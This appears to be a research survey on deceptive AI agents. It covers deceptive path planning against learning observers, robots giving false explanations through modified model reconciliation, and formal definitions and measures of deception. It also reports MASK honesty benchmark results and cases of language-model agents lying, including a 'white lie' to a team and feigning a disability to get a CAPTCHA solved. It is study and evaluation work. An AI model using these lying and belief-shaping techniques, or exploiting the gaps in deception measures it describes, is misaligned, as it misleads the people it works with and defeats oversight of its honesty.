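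This limit protects the defender less than it seems to. Cates and colleagues justify it with the example of a thief who grows suspicious because the same door keeps opening. Suppose there are three doors and the showroom has 20 possible positions. Under the thief's model, that door has a 1 in 3 chance of opening each time, compared with 1 in 20 under the rival hypothesis, so each repetition would make him more confident in his model. A real thief would be more likely to consider a third hypothesis, that someone has rigged the doors.

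The tests used four standard types of planning problem in which half of the attacker's moves could slip in another direction. Even if the slips were spread evenly over three directions, each would have a probability of about 1 in 6, compared with 1 in 16 under the rival hypothesis on the smallest grid. The grid defenders therefore probably always had the maximum of 15 steps the researchers allowed. On the largest basic grid, the defender cut the attacker's expected reward from 0.83 to 0.24. Cates and colleagues report that the defender could guarantee trapping the attacker in a domain with puddles he can wade through and on the smaller maps of a rock-collecting domain. On the two larger rock-collecting maps, the planner ran out of time after 30 minutes. All these results assume that the attacker behaves as the defender's model predicts.

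### Observers who learn from past journeys

Thieves who watch the same van every week can compare its routes with its destinations. Cao and colleagues study this situation over 400 journeys with five candidate goals. They first train the observer, a neural network for sequences, on direct routes. On each journey, it receives the first 40 to 60 per cent of the agent's path and assigns a probability to each goal. It then receives the whole path and the true goal, and adjusts once before the next journey. The agent receives the observer's probabilities after each journey and can adjust too.

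An agent that adjusts only in this way always responds to the previous version of the observer. Cao and colleagues try to overcome this delay with a method called DeMP, which updates the agent at two levels. In the formulas below, θ is the set of numbers that define the agent's behaviour. The loss is low when the agent earns a high reward and the observer's probabilities are close to equal.

After each journey: θ ← θ − 0.001 × (the gradient of that journey's loss)

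After every two journeys: starting θ ← starting θ − 0.0001 × (the gradient of the loss after both adjustments)

The gradient measures how the loss changes with θ. The first update responds to the observer's latest prediction. The second changes the starting values for the next pair of updates, aiming for values from which the agent can adapt quickly.

The reward includes an arrival bonus equal to the goal's value times 1 − P, where P is the probability that the observer assigned to the true goal. If the goal's value is the 100 points given for arrival in the maps, reducing P from 0.9 to 0.2 adds 70 points before discounting, enough to offset the penalty for 70 straight steps. The agent therefore has a strong incentive to take detours.

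Cao and colleagues ran each experiment 100 times, comparing DeMP with an honest agent, the ambiguity model, DEAM and a naive agent that made only the first kind of update. The ambiguity model did well at first because the observer had trained only on direct routes. Over successive journeys, the observer got better at recognising the true goal of every agent except DeMP. By the last journey, it identified the other agents' goals early in the path but assigned DeMP's true goal a low probability for most of the way. DeMP's paths were slightly longer than the other agents'.

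A fixed strategy can work even against an observer that learns. On the two-goal example grid, an agent can walk six steps up and then turn left or right, depending on that day's goal. The first 60 per cent of its path is the same either way, so an observer who sees only that part learns nothing about the day's goal, even after 400 journeys. A fixed strategy becomes vulnerable when its early steps depend on the goal. It also matters whether the true goal changes, because if it stayed the same throughout a run, the observer could learn to name it without looking at the path. The paper's appendix says that the goal is drawn at random for each episode, but also that each experiment begins by drawing one of five pairs of start and goal.

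Cao and colleagues attribute DeMP's success to anticipation. They prove that the exact gradient for the second update contains a term for how the agent's path will change the observer. But their program uses an approximation to save computation, and it appears to leave this term out. An agent that sees only the observer's predictions couldn't calculate the term exactly, because it depends on the observer's internal parameters. The second update seems to help, since performance fell to about the naive agent's level when the researchers applied it after every journey instead of every two. But DeMP's paths also became much more varied than the naive agent's, and variety alone might make the agent hard for a learning observer to predict. None of the comparisons included an agent that picked at random from a large set of misleading routes.

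The pursuit test used agents and observers that had been through 50, 200 or 400 journeys together, and added a pirate who headed for the goal the observer ranked highest. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination. The pirate caught every type of agent more often as the observer's experience grew, but it caught DeMP least often at all three stages, and DeMP's rate of being caught rose more slowly. Neither side learned during the chases, so the test doesn't show how DeMP would fare against a pirate who improves with each pursuit.

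These tests all used grid maps and a program as the observer. The program makes one small adjustment after each journey, whereas a person might notice a repeated trick after two or three. The agent also learns how likely the observer thought each destination was, which few real agents could find out. A van driver trying to mislead thieves about which bank she is heading for would, at best, learn where they had waited. That would reveal their first choice but not how close she came to changing it.

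## Lying through explanations

The agents described so far mislead observers through their actions. A robot that works with people also has to explain its plans in words, since its teammates will ask why it took a longer route. The standard method for computing honest explanations can produce false ones with only one change.

That method is model reconciliation. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) assumes that a good plan puzzles someone only because her model of the task differs from the robot's. The robot explains the plan by correcting her model until the plan is optimal in it. If she reasons as well as the robot does, she then can't think of a better plan.

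To find the corrections, the program writes each model as a set of simple statements, such as "driving requires a tucked arm". Let Mᴿ be the robot's set, Mᴴ the human's, and Mᴿ Δ Mᴴ the statements that appear in only one of them. An explanation E has to meet two conditions:

1. E contains only changes from Mᴿ Δ Mᴴ.
2. The plan is optimal in Mᴴ after the changes in E.

Condition 1 keeps the explanation truthful, because the robot can add only what is in its own model and remove only what is not. The smallest set of changes that meets both conditions is called a minimally complete explanation.

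Chakraborti and colleagues use the example of Fetch, a mobile robot that may topple over if it drives without first tucking in its arm and lowering its torso. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so Fetch moves a block by picking it up, tucking, driving and putting it down. A person who doesn't know about these requirements sees no reason for the tuck.

She is missing three facts, so there are eight possible sets of corrections, counting the empty one. The smallest set that works contains only the fact that driving requires a tucked arm. But if she later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, the plan will look wrong again, because she still doesn't know that tucking lowers the torso and so expects a separate crouch. A minimally monotonic explanation prevents this by keeping the plan optimal whatever other true facts she learns. For Fetch, it consists of two facts, that tucking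 lowers the torso and either one of the others.

Researchers continue to develop honest explanations of this kind. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) uses them when a user and a robot disagree about the state of the world. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) cites evidence that people find such explanations natural.

### Dropping the requirement of truth

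The 2017 paper ends with a warning that a planner could deceive people if its explanations no longer had to agree with its own model. In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019) show how this could happen by removing condition 1. The same search then returns any set of changes that makes the plan look optimal, whether or not the changes are true.

*(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (2019) illustrates the result with a rescue team. Two teammates are searching a building after an earthquake, and one is following a long, winding route. The other has the original floor plan, which shows a much shorter way through a door on the left, and asks why. Rubble has blocked the shorter way in several places. Mentioning only one of them isn't enough to explain the route, so a truthful answer has to list them all.

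Suppose the door opens onto four passages to the same ward. All four are blocked further along, and any of them would otherwise be quicker than the robot's route. If the robot lists only three of the blocked passages, its teammate will ask why it didn't take the fourth. It could instead tell her that the door is blocked, which is false but rules out all four passages at once and makes the long route look like the best one.

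In a similar example from *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, a robot has to photograph a swimming pool and could explain its route with either two true corrections to the human's model or one lie. It could deny that there is a door to the pool, which Chakraborti and Kambhampati call a lie of omission because it removes something real from the human's model. Or it could claim that rubble blocks the door, which they call a lie of commission because it adds something false. Both lies have the same effect, and they note that one fact can fall into either category depending on how the programmer has written the model.

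The robot could even report a monster in the area. Neither model contains a monster, so the planner would need a source of new ideas. Chakraborti and Kambhampati suggest a database of related words, and Sreedharan and colleagues also suggest language models.

A robot can also use a lie of omission to repair an explanation that has stopped working. If Fetch's observer learns that driving requires a lowered torso, the robot can truthfully tell her that tucking lowers it. It can also falsely deny that it needs to lower its torso, which restores her earlier model, in which the plan made sense.

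Chakraborti and Kambhampati then drop the requirement that the plan be optimal in the robot's own model. A robot that took the long route because of a planning error could give the same excuse about the door. The human can't tell from the explanation alone whether the robot made such an error or had a good plan and gave a short excuse.

### The cost of searching for a lie

Suppose the planner describes the building with 20 true-or-false statements. In the human's model, 12 of them are true, including that the door exists, and only the four blocked passages are missing. The table compares three searches that each try the shortest explanations first.

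| What the robot may tell her | Possible sets of changes | Shortest that works | Models checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| True corrections only | 2⁴ = 16 | 4 changes | 16 |
| Denials of what she believes | 2¹² = 4,096 | 1 change | At most 13 |
| Anything | 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 | 1 change | At most 21 |

The truthful search is small because it can move only towards the robot's own model. Without that target, any combination of statements is a candidate. Chakraborti and Kambhampati quote the narrator of a Mark Haddon novel, who says that only one thing happened at a given time and place but infinitely many things didn't. Their formula for the number of candidate models gives a larger figure than the table because it double-counts the statements that the two models share.

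They conclude that the truth is much easier to compute than a lie, but the last column shows that this depends on the lie. A one-statement lie takes about as much searching as the truth does here, and a simple denial may take less. The truth takes less searching when no simple lie will do. If a convincing lie needs two statements that fit together, the unrestricted search may have to check 211 models, and if it needs three, 1,351.

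The shortest answer from the unrestricted search is never longer than the shortest truthful one, though, because the search can also return true corrections. It would therefore reach the four true corrections after at most 6,196 models if it found nothing shorter. A robot defending a bad plan has no true explanation to find, so it might search all 1,048,576 models without success.

Each check is slow because the program has to find out whether the changed model allows a better plan. Even the truthful search can take a long time. In the 2017 tests with blocks, raising the number of differences between the models from 3 to 10 increased the search time from 2 to 48 seconds on the easiest problem, and from 18 seconds to nearly two hours on the hardest. *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020) uses a logic solver to look for the shortest true explanations instead.

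*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* points out that optimal planning is undecidable for systems that mix discrete actions with continuous quantities, so the check is impossible in general for those systems. The paper also questions whether explanations need optimal plans at all. Under a looser standard, the robot would only have to make its plan look reasonable. That could take fewer true corrections, but a smaller lie could also be enough.

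### What the agent knows and who gains

The table uses the rescue scenario to compare a false excuse for a route with four other ways to manage a teammate's beliefs.

| Technique | What the agent knows | What the human comes to believe | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| White lie: it says the door is blocked | The door is clear, but the passages beyond it are not | The door is blocked, so the long route is best | Both, through a shorter conversation |
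| Belief shaping: it reports an area as searched and clear | The report is false | She should search elsewhere | The team, if the agent's division of the work is a good one |
| Omission: it corrects only the errors that affect its plan | She has other errors | The plan is right, and so is the rest of her map | Both save time, but she keeps the errors |
| Explanation after the decision: it says the two halves of the building don't connect on the upper side | This is true but played no part in its planning | This was its reason | She does, through a simpler account |
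| Changing the surroundings: it blocks her way to the right | She has the keys to the left-hand door, and it needs to get through | She has to go left | The agent, while she takes a longer route |

The white lie leaves the teammate with a false belief about the building, although she understands the plan correctly. Belief shaping, by contrast, is meant to change what she does next. Chakraborti and Kambhampati note that the agent could have sent her correct information instead, but the lie may be shorter.

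Even the honest method leaves out information by design. In the 2017 blocks tests, the human's model lacked ten parts of the robot's, and the shortest complete explanations supplied only two or three of them. In the swimming-pool example, the human later notices a collapsed wall that seems to open a quicker route. The robot then has to add that rubble blocks that route too, a fact its first answer left out.

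An agent can also exploit such gaps. Some versions of model reconciliation ask the human questions about her beliefs, and a planner could use her answers to find mistaken beliefs that allow a shorter explanation. Chakraborti and Kambhampati say this sounds worrying but is legitimate by the usual standards for a good explanation. Whether it counts as deception depends on how deception is defined.

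Explanations invented after a decision range from harmless to self-serving. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (Sakai and Nagai, 2021) describes a hypothetical robot that solves a maths problem with a complicated formula, then explains the answer with a diagram. The diagram gives the user a valid way to reach the answer, though not the one the robot used. The paper contrasts this with a robot that breaks a cup, buys a new one and says that the old one was dirty, or that the new one is a birthday present. These explanations benefit the robot by hiding its fault.

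Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, trace the tactic of changing the surroundings to earlier work in which a robot arranges things so that a teammate comes across unexpected help. In the rescue case, the arrangement works against her instead. Her beliefs about her route may all be true, since it really is blocked, but she doesn't know that her teammate blocked it or why.

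### Whether the lies help the team

The case for lying in the rescue scenario is that communication is limited, so one statement is better than four. This argument is based only on the amount of communication needed, and leaves out everything that happens afterwards. Chakraborti and Kambhampati presented the scenario as a thought experiment and asked people for their opinions, so their study provides no evidence that a team with a lying member would find more victims.

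The teammate still believes the lie when she makes her later plans. If she finds an injured person near the door, she may carry him the long way round. Suppose the lie saves 30 seconds on the radio, and avoiding the door would add five minutes to her route. The team then loses time on average if there is more than a 1 in 10 chance that she will need the door.

Belief shaping carries a greater risk. If the agent reports an area as clear and is then delayed before it gets there, nobody will search it. The agent also has to predict correctly how its teammate will react. In trials reported in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), some robots wrongly assumed that their partner liked or disliked taking risks. Their teams earned less reward and completed fewer tasks, both in simulation and with people. An agent that shapes beliefs relies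 on the same kind of prediction, though the trials weren't about lying.

Sreedharan and colleagues point out that the agent's information may be wrong, because of a faulty sensor or a recent change. Suppose the robot has mistaken a shadow for rubble in one of the four passages. A teammate who hears the robot's actual list might know that the passage is clear and say so. If she hears only that the door is blocked, she has no reason to mention the passage.

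Their book describes RADAR, a decision-support program for firefighters that uses such objections. In one example, it explains its plan to a commander with two corrections: she has to alert the fire chief before deploying large engines and before deploying rescuers. She accepts the correction about rescuers but rejects the other, and the program makes a new plan using her version. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) formalizes such exchanges, separating what is true from what the agent knows so that the user can correct the agent's false beliefs. This can't work if the agent has invented its reason, because the user would be correcting a belief the agent never had.

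Lying also has a downside if people find out. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate that declined to help them immediately. Trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot gave a reason, but it recovered better over time if the robot did. A false reason might restore trust just as well until someone found out. Sakai and Nagai think people generally start out believing that robots don't lie, and warn that a robot that only lied would make its explanations worthless.

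Some indirect evidence suggests that deception lowers trust even when people enjoy it. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025), participants found a robot more fun when it playfully tricked them while handing something over, but they rated it less reliable, less ethical and less transparent. The robot deceived them with its movements, so the result may not apply to false explanations.

Sreedharan and colleagues expect people to judge a harmful lie more harshly than an honest mistake. Chakraborti and Kambhampati, who proposed the technique, think lies are hard to justify between partners who work together repeatedly, unless designers can measure trust and include it in the calculation. They want evidence of gains over many interactions before anyone deploys an agent that uses it.

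### False explanations from language models

Chakraborti and Kambhampati stress that, apart from the omissions in its shortest explanations, a planner of this kind lies only if someone programs it to. A language model has no built-in truth requirement for a programmer to remove, because it can generate a plausible reason without checking it against an explicit model of the task.

*Trilemma* (2026) gives examples from language-model agents dividing up work in a team. One agent knew that a colleague, Alice, had privately said she would fail at a platform review. It took the review itself and told the team that it wanted to develop its skills in that area. In its reasoning before sending the message, it called this "a white lie" that would protect her. Other agents made false claims about logistics or invented events.

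As in the rescue case, the agent gave one false reason to make a decision look sensible, but it did so to protect a confidence rather than to be brief. The team formed a false belief about the agent's preferences, and Alice's secret stayed private. The agent could probably have protected her without lying if it had announced the assignments and given no reason.

The motive can also be purely selfish. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) cites an earlier case in which a language model pretended to have a vision disability to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep automated programs out. The person gained nothing from the lie and might have refused if he had known the real reason.

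Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found in *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* that false explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) warns that systems with a better understanding of people's mental states coordinate with them better but are also more likely to manipulate them.

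A designer can check a planner's explanation by comparing each correction with the statements in the planner's own model. A language model provides no such list. In the example from *Trilemma*, the lie showed in the reasoning generated before the message, but Alice's teammates would have needed access to that reasoning to detect it.

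## Deciding whether a behaviour counts as deception

Telling a teammate that a clear door is blocked is obviously deception. It is harder to judge an agent that misleads someone without saying anything false, or that says something false by mistake. Researchers have proposed definitions based on the observer's beliefs about the agent, the agent's intentions, or the effect on the listener, and these definitions classify several ordinary cases differently.

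### The observer's beliefs about the agent

In their 2021 Bayesian account, Sreedharan and colleagues describe an observer who considers several models of the agent, each covering its goal, abilities and starting situation. Let Mᴿ be the model the agent really follows, and τ the behaviour seen so far. They propose two scores:

deception(τ) ∝ −P(Mᴿ | τ)

obfuscation(τ) ∝ H(M | τ)

H is Shannon entropy, which here measures how unsure the observer is about which model is true. The deception score ranges from −1, when she is certain of the true model, to 0, when she gives it no chance.

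Sreedharan and colleagues describe deception as behaviour meant to make someone believe something false. But the formula only measures how little the observer believes the truth, and she can disbelieve the truth without believing anything false. The table shows three possible states of belief, including Sreedharan and colleagues' hypothesis that the agent is following a model the observer hasn't thought of.

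| Observer | P(true goal) | P(decoy) | P(unknown model) | Deception | Obfuscation (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.92 |
| Baffled | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.92 |
| Undecided | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 1.58 |

The fooled and baffled observers get identical scores, although the fooled one will guard the wrong place and the baffled one knows that something is odd. Masters and Sardina's magnitude, which subtracts the true goal's probability from the decoy's, distinguishes them, since it is 0.7 for the fooled observer and 0 for the baffled one.

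An agent's behaviour can realistically leave an observer baffled. In *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020) showed people an office robot that might be fetching coffee or mail, or doing something else. One group saw it take a roundabout route from which it could no longer reach the mail. Under older measures of legibility, this would be strong evidence that its goal was the coffee, but 27 of the 30 people whose answers the researchers kept thought its goal was neither. When another group saw the robot take an expected route to the coffee, 28 of 31 named the right goal.

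### When meeting expectations misleads

An awkward consequence of the Bayesian account is that explicable behaviour, which matches what the observer expects, can get the highest possible deception score. Suppose an office manager thinks a corridor is closed. The robot knows it has reopened but takes the long way round, because seeing the robot enter the corridor would alarm her. None of the models she considers includes an open corridor, so the true model has a probability of 0 and the detour gets the maximum score.

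Sreedharan and colleagues accept this result because the detour reinforces her mistake. They suggest that the detour could count as a white lie, told only to make the interaction easier. In a milder version, the agent considers only plans that are optimal in its own model and picks the one closest to her expectations. They call this a lie by omission because the agent leaves her mistake uncorrected but doesn't choose a worse plan to support it.

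However, the robot would get the same score if it went straight down the corridor. She gives the true model a probability of 0, which Bayes' rule can't raise, so every route scores as maximally deceptive, including the one that would show her she was wrong. The direct route sharply raises the probability of the unknown model, while the detour keeps it low. To capture what is misleading about the detour, a judge would need to ask whether it made her more confident in her false models, as well as how much she believed the true one.

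### The agent's intentions

Many philosophers hold that deception has to be intentional. Ward and colleagues turned this requirement into a formal test, which Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, summarise and apply. They use structural causal games, which are diagrams of how chance events and the players' decisions affect each player's reward. The test looks only at behaviour, so it doesn't require access to anyone's thoughts:

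- **Belief:** An agent believes a statement φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ was false.
- **Intention:** An agent intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. If the outcome were guaranteed anyway, the agent would be willing to switch to the other policy.
- **Deception:** Agent S deceives agent T about φ if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes φ, and S does not believe φ.

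Their example is a war game between two players, S and T. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S chooses to defend or retreat, and T sees that choice before deciding whether to attack. T wants to attack only if S is weak. S gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

In the equilibrium that Sahbane and colleagues analyse, S always defends, and T attacks only if S retreats. A weak S gets 2 points for defending, because T leaves it alone, and would get 1 for retreating. If T were certain not to attack, a weak S would get 3 points for retreating, so it would switch to the honest policy. It therefore defends in order to prevent the attack. T acts as though S were strong and would have attacked on learning otherwise, so T has a false belief. A weak S does not share that belief, which completes the test.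 (The paper's example says that S does not believe it is weak, but the definition requires that S not believe it is strong.)

Both types of S defend, so T learns nothing from the defence, and its probability that S is strong stays at 0.9. The defence still counts as deception under the causal test, which compares S's action with an honest policy, under which a weak S would have retreated and revealed that it was weak. It would not count under a definition based only on changes in T's beliefs.

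Because the test defines belief by behaviour, it treats 51 per cent and 99 per cent confidence alike as belief if an observer would act the same way at both. If nothing she does depends on φ, she has no belief about it, so nobody can deceive her about it. Many observers in the planning papers only watch, so a judge would have to give them a decision, such as which bank to guard, before applying the test.

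Sahbane and colleagues also wrote a program that checks a policy for deception in every possible state of a game. In two simple games, using it to reject deceptive policies during training led to the best honest policy. A cruder method, which trained S as though it couldn't influence T's decision, also prevented deception. But in a game where S has to help T bet on the right number, this method left S with no reason to tell T anything useful. The checker needs a full causal model of the game and a safe policy to start from, and few real situations provide either.

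Some definitions require a further purpose. In the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2020), a deceiver creates a false belief to reach an ulterior goal, and the deception succeeds only once that goal is achieved. The van driver from the opening example therefore hasn't succeeded until the cash is safe, even if the thieves are already waiting at the wrong bank.

### The effect on the listener

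Abdulhai and colleagues, in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, judge a conversation by what it does to the listener's beliefs. They describe the world as k facts, each true (1) or false (0), and write the whole list as φ. The listener's belief b gives each fact a value between 0 and 1. If the speaker makes n statements, two of their measures are:

deceptive regret = (1/n) × the sum over all statements of |bₜ − bₜ₋₁|

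belief misalignment = (1/n) × (|φ − bₙ| − |φ − b₀|)

The vertical bars denote the sum of the differences across all the facts. Regret measures how much the listener changes her mind, while misalignment measures how much further she ends up from the truth.

Suppose a house has a garden but no garage, and a buyer initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to each being there. The seller says there is a garage, which raises the buyer's belief in it to 0.9. Regret and misalignment are both 0.4. If the seller had instead truthfully mentioned the garden and raised the buyer's belief in it to 0.9, regret would still be 0.4, but misalignment would be −0.4.

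However, the misalignment score can hide a lie. If the seller mentions both the garden and the garage in one statement, the truth about the garden cancels the lie about the garage, and the score is 0. Dividing by n, the number of statements, also lowers the score in longer conversations. If the seller tells only the garage lie and adds nine statements that don't affect the buyer's beliefs, the score is 0.04 instead of 0.4.

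To see which measure best matches human judgement, Abdulhai and colleagues had 20 people rate 60 dialogues between language models. The correlation with these ratings was 0.79 for misalignment, 0.74 for regret and 0.61 for a simple count of false statements. With so few dialogues, the small gap between misalignment and regret could be due to chance. The scores also depend on how well another language model estimated the listener's beliefs.

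Despite its name, deceptive regret doesn't measure what the listener loses. The paper does give her a reward function and assumes that she chooses the best action given her beliefs, which is enough to define a loss:

loss = reward from the action she would have taken before the conversation − reward from the action she takes after it

A judge would calculate both rewards using the true facts. This measure doesn't count a false belief that never affects what the listener does, and it can be negative for a white lie that helps her. A judge using it would also blame a speaker whose true statement led the listener into a bad decision.

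### Five test cases

The cases below apply these definitions to situations in which a judge might hesitate.

1. **An expected feint:** A footballer leans left and sends the ball right. The defender knows the trick and goes right.
2. **A misleading truth:** The van driver is taking cash to South Bank. She tells the thieves' informant, truthfully, that she has a delivery for North Bank, but doesn't mention that it is tomorrow's.
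3. **An honest mistake:** A rescue robot's sensor fails, and it reports that a room is empty when someone is trapped inside.
4. **A shortened explanation:** Fetch, the robot that tucks its arm before driving, tells a person that driving requires a tucked arm. It leaves out two facts about its torso.
5. **An explicable detour:** The office robot avoids the reopened corridor so that the manager won't stop it.

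| Case | Bayesian score | Intention test | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected feint | Not deceptive | Not deceptive | Not deceptive |
| Misleading truth | Deceptive | Deceptive | Depends on which facts the judge tracks |
| Honest mistake | Not deceptive | Not deceptive | Deceptive |
| Shortened explanation | Deceptive | Depends on the alternative | Not deceptive |
| Explicable detour | Deceptive | Deceptive | Not deceptive |

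Under all three definitions, the footballer did not deceive the defender, because the defender ends up with the right belief. None of the definitions covers failed attempts, so a judge who wanted to penalise trying to deceive would need a separate rule. A player who knows that the defender expects a feint can instead lean right and go right. The intention test would count this as deception even though the lean was accurate.

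When a true statement misleads, misalignment depends on which facts are on the list. If the list includes only whether the driver has a delivery for North Bank, the informant's beliefs have moved closer to the truth, but if it includes where today's cash is going, they have moved further away. A judge who checks only the speaker's statements can miss this kind of deception.

The definitions differ most clearly on honest mistakes. The robot's report gives the teammate an accurate picture of the robot's model, which is what the Bayesian score measures. Under the intention test, the robot isn't deceptive because it believes what it says. Misalignment compares the teammate's beliefs with the actual room, so it counts the report as deception. Abdulhai and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the speaker always sees the true state of the world. A listener who can't assume this has to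 work out what the speaker believes. The dialogue system in *Eliminating deceptions and mistaken belief to infer conversational implicature* uses explicit rules to do this. It treats a false claim as a mistake if the speaker seems to believe it sincerely. If the claim seems fraudulent, the system infers that the speaker wants to be believed.

The person listening to Fetch starts out missing three facts and ends up missing two, so her misalignment falls. But she still doesn't have the robot's full model, so the explanation counts as deceptive under the Bayesian score, which would be just as high if Fetch had said nothing.

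The intention test gives different answers for Fetch depending on what the robot would otherwise have done. If the alternative is silence, the robot explains itself so that the observer will accept the plan. She accepts it while falsely believing that the torso doesn't matter, and the robot doesn't share that belief, so all three conditions for deception hold. If the alternative is a full explanation, which she would also have accepted, the robot chooses the short one only to save time. It then doesn't intend her decision in the required sense, so the explanation isn't deceptive. The conditions don't require the robot to rely on the false belief. If they did, Fetch's explanation wouldn't count as deceptive in either comparison.

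The intention test agrees with the Bayesian score on the explicable detour, but for a different reason. If the manager were certain to leave the robot alone, the robot would take the corridor, so it chose the detour to influence her. Misalignment is 0 because she was already sure, wrongly, that the corridor was closed. Anyone who thinks that keeping someone in error can be deceptive will find this score too lenient.

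Judging deception by loss gives the same result as judging it by misalignment in most of these cases, provided the false belief changes what someone does. The results differ when a false belief does no harm, as with a white lie that never affects the route a teammate later takes.

### Measuring honesty in language models

It is hard to tell a language model's lies from its errors because there is no written record of what it believes. Many tests of truthfulness only check whether the answers are correct, so a model can score well by knowing more.

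*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates lying from being mistaken by asking each model about the same fact with and without pressure to lie. It has 1,500 human-written scenarios, 500 of them private. In one type of scenario, the model's instructions give it damaging facts and encourage it to tell a user something else. In others, the model must continue a draft that contains falsehoods or defend a false claim it has already made.

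To find out what a model believes, the researchers ask it a neutral question three times. For yes-or-no facts, they also ask two related questions. They record that the model has no belief if its answers are inconsistent. Another language model then extracts the claim from each answer, and a program compares them. A statement that contradicts the belief counts as a lie, even if the belief is wrong. The researchers score accuracy separately by comparing the belief with the facts.

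In a published selection of models tested in early 2025, the lowest rate of lying was 27 per cent of scenarios, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the highest was 63 per cent, for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The automated labels matched labels assigned by hand in 86 per cent of 150 sampled cases. When the researchers removed the pressure to lie and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its answers matched the labels 84 per cent of the time.

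Newer models have done much better. On the private scenarios, the top score on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard is 96.3 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95.3 per cent when it reasons before answering. Nearly all the scores were already in the September 2025 edition, Scale AI's *MASK*, so the leaderboard is a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

The leaderboard scores are not directly comparable with the figures in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). The leaderboard score is the share of responses that are not lies, so it includes evasive answers and cases where the model has no clear belief, which together make up about 25 to 35 per cent of responses. The report gives the share of responses that are honest, which was about 45 per cent for Code World Model and 88.3 per cent for gpt-oss-120b. A model that lied in 10 per cent of scenarios, evaded in 30 per cent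 and was honest in 60 per cent would score 90 on the leaderboard and 60 in the report.

The choice of measure can affect whether a company considers a model safe to release. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) defines deception as the rate of lying and measures it with a modified version of MASK. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the company set a limit of 50 per cent dishonesty on MASK, then released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent. In the coding model's card, xAI argued that this posed no serious concern because it didn't expect people to use the model as a general assistant.

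MASK covers only part of what the definitions above count as deception. Its developers deliberately left out lies of omission, so it could miss both the van driver's true but misleading statement and Fetch's shortened explanation. In a discussion of the announcement post, *The MASK Benchmark*, a team member said the evaluation marks such omissions as evasion, although they still manipulate what the user believes.

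MASK can also miss outright lies. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a scenario about rodents in a church, in which MASK checks only whether the model lies about what the staff knew. The model didn't lie about that, so MASK labelled its response as not deceptive, even though the model invented other details, including that the church was working with pest control. According to the paper, this is less of a problem for comparing models than for deciding whether a particular response is deceptive.

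MASK's definition of lying also requires an intent to deceive, but the researchers built that intent into the scenarios instead of checking for it in each response. Some prompts ask directly for a false claim, including about half of those that request disinformation, so a model that complies may be following instructions rather than pursuing a goal of its own. An evaluation would match the intention test more closely if it varied the incentive, for example by telling the model that the audience already believes the claim and checking whether it still lies.

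Ren and colleagues looked for a motive indirectly, by inferring from each model's choices how much it preferred honest outcomes, such as returning a lost wallet, to dishonest ones, such as falsifying a financial report. Models with a stronger preference for honesty lied less often. This suggests that the lies partly reflect stable preferences, but a correlation across models doesn't show why a model lied in any one case.

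A more direct approach is to read the model's written reasoning. The benchmark DeceptionBench (Ji et al., 2025) uses this reasoning to judge the model's behaviour. This works only when the model writes its reasoning in a usable form. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) left one model out of a DeceptionBench comparison because, after further training, the model could hardly produce the required format.

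A model's honesty under pressure may also be a poor predictor of how well it can deceive. *Lies We Can See* (2026) ran the MASK honesty test on 12 models that also played a game in which an impostor has to avoid detection. There was no statistically significant link between a model's honesty score and how often it won as the impostor. GPT-5 scored high on honesty and still won about as often as the average model. Twelve models are too few to rule out a link, and answering a single question is very different from keeping up a pretence throughout a game.

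## Testing whether observers are misled

Under any definition of deception, judging whether an observer was deceived requires finding out what the observer believed. Most of the planning papers calculated that belief with a program, and only a few asked people. Asking people is difficult because a wrong answer can have several causes.

### What to ask, and when

Suppose the agent on the earlier two-goal grid walks left to (−2,0), up to (−2,6) and then right to its true goal at (4,6). A tester stops the video after five steps and asks viewers which goal the agent is heading for, and 80 per cent name the decoy.

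To find out how much of this the route caused, the tester needs a second group to watch five steps of an honest agent with the same goal. The estimate depends on which route the honest agent takes. If it goes up first, viewers can only guess and about half will be wrong, so the misleading route added about 30 percentage points. If it goes right first, hardly anyone will be wrong, and the misleading route seems to have fooled nearly all of the 80 per cent. The fairest comparison is with the route an honest agent would normally take.

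Asking viewers to choose between two goals also hides how many of them are undecided. If 60 per cent pick the wrong goal, 20 per cent may have believed in the decoy while the other 80 per cent guessed, half of them wrongly. A confidence rating or a "can't tell" option helps to separate these groups. If the observer's job is to guard something, the tester can ask which goal she would guard.

Almost everyone gets the answer right late in the journey, so asking only at the end would make any route look harmless. But someone who has to answer at every step may start looking for a trick. Testers can avoid both problems by showing each person one clip and stopping it at different moments for different people.

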